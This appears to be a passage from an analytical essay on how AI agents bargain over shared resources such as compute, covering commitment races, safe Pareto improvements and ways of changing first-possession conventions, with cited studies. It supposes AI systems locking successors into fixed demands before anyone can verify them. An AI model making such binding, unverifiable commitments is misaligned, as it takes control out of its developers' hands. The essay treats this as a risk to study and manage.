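DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes such contests in two phases. In the first, each agent chooses a program to bargain for it. It can commit to one program or only to limits on the programs it might use. It can also open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or take time to think and develop better ways of committing. This phase ends when both agents know which single program the other has chosen. In the second, the programs make demands and state what they will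 do if bargaining fails, such as walk away or fight. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly.

An agent's program can base its demand on the other agent's program. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other will give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. Two such agents might not always avoid a clash, even if they read each other's programs first.

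The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”*, a follow-up post from a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, explains why an agent might refuse to look. If A can tell that B has looked, A can lock in a high demand, expecting B to adapt. Suppose A would then demand 60 of the next 100 hours on a cluster, leaving B with 40. If B instead commits to demanding 60 without looking, it gets 60 if A's program gives way and nothing otherwise. B therefore expects to do better by committing without looking if it thinks A is more than two-thirds likely to give way.

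A may reason in the same way. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent before either can verify what the other has done. A binding demand helps an agent only if the other side learns of it before committing to its own.

One of DiGiovanni's examples of a partial commitment is putting strong norms of impartial bargaining into a publicly auditable model specification, a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. The developer might require an agent never to demand terms that it would reject in the other agent's place. Two agents with equal claims then could not both demand 60 percent, but neither would have committed to an exact demand before learning about the situation. For unequal claims, developers would still have to choose between norms like those behind the 6–2 and 3–3 schedules.

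An impartial agent also needs protection from rigid ones, so it might promise fair terms only to agents that make a similar commitment. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that conditional promises like this can make cooperation stable, but they require agents to reveal their strategies or even their source code. Companies may be unwilling to do that. Auditors would also have to test whether the model follows its specification, which shows only what the developer intended.

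Agents could instead make failed bargaining less harmful. Under a "safe Pareto improvement", all agents end up better off than they would have been, whatever their original strategies were. For example, they might make the same demands as before but accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Because the demands don't change, an early mover gives up nothing by agreeing to this. But as DiGiovanni points out, these arrangements also leave bargaining power as it was.

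Safe Pareto improvements can help the loser. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of a game of chicken in which the winner gets 5, the loser gets 1, and each player loses 9 if neither swerves. Another outcome is worth 8 to one player and 0 to the other, but the second player would never choose it alone. If both commit to using that outcome when one of them swerves, and to sharing the proceeds, they can play a milder version of the game. The winner still gets 5 but the loser gets 3, which halves the gap between them, and each loses only 2 if neither swerves. A coin toss might appeal to neither player, because each might expect to win the original game.

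Developers would have to settle all this before they give agents the means to bind themselves or their successors. A single binding demand made before then, or a commitment that nobody else can verify, could defeat the effort.

### Changing a convention that already exists

Latecomers could try to end an established first-possession convention by refusing to yield. Independent agents rarely do so together, but a developer can give all its agents the same instruction on the same day. In the running example, a holder gets 4 when a challenger yields and expects −3 when one fights. Taking turns would give it an average of 2, so it does better by taking turns once more than two in seven challengers fight. A latecomer expects to lose 3 in each fight and would recover that loss within about two rounds of taking turns.

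The latecomers must make clear that they will stop fighting once holders agree to take turns. Otherwise a holder can't tell their campaign from an attempt to take the machine for good. No developer will want to start alone, but each could pledge to join, with the pledge binding only once developers responsible for, say, 30 percent of challenges have signed it.

This could work for slots on a shared cluster. But if a company legally owns the machine, taking it is theft, and latecomers could only refuse to trade on the usual terms. Even refusing might be illegal if competitors planned it together, and Torges leaves open how far antitrust law would let developers coordinate. Holders could also defeat the campaign by offering a few developers better terms before enough of them had signed.

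Compensating holders would avoid the fight, but only if the change increases the total payoff. If a round on the machine is worth 4 to either agent, taking turns moves 2 per round from A to B, so B would have to give back its whole gain. If a round is instead worth 8 to B and 4 to A, taking turns gives B 4 and A 2 per round on average. If B then pays A 2.5 per round, A ends up with 4.5 instead of 4, and B with 1.5 instead of nothing. Both gain, but A still gets three times as much as B.

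A government could pay holders itself, perhaps with money from auctioning new capacity. It would have to exclude claims made after a date it had already announced, or agents would rush to claim machines and collect the payment.

A platform that controls access can change the rule on its own, ideally before anyone holds the resource. A cloud provider can replace first possession by rewriting its scheduler, and governments can replace it for the resources they allocate. People treated the first serious proposal to auction radio spectrum as a joke, according to Forethought, but the first such auction in the United States raised more than $600 million.

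If the platform lets its users decide, the voting rule matters. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had language models represent three groups and vote on plans. In games with GPT-4.1, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, all at one group's expense. When everyone had to agree, only two offers passed, and both benefited all the groups. Unanimity would let holders veto any rule that takes something from them. Majority rule would let latecomers outvote holders if they were the majority, but it would also let a majority of holders exploit latecomers.

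Better information might help the agents find plans that nobody wants to veto. In a later test that required unanimity, Ali showed the proposing agent how many groups would gain from each plan. Agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31 in 60 games. But two of the four plans benefited everyone, so an agent choosing at random would also have proposed one of them in about 30 games.

A platform may be reluctant to change the rule if it runs its own agents or earns most of its money from large holders. Holders could also threaten to move to a competitor that respects their claims. A government could apply the same rule to every platform under its control, but it would have to do so before it too became dependent on the holders.
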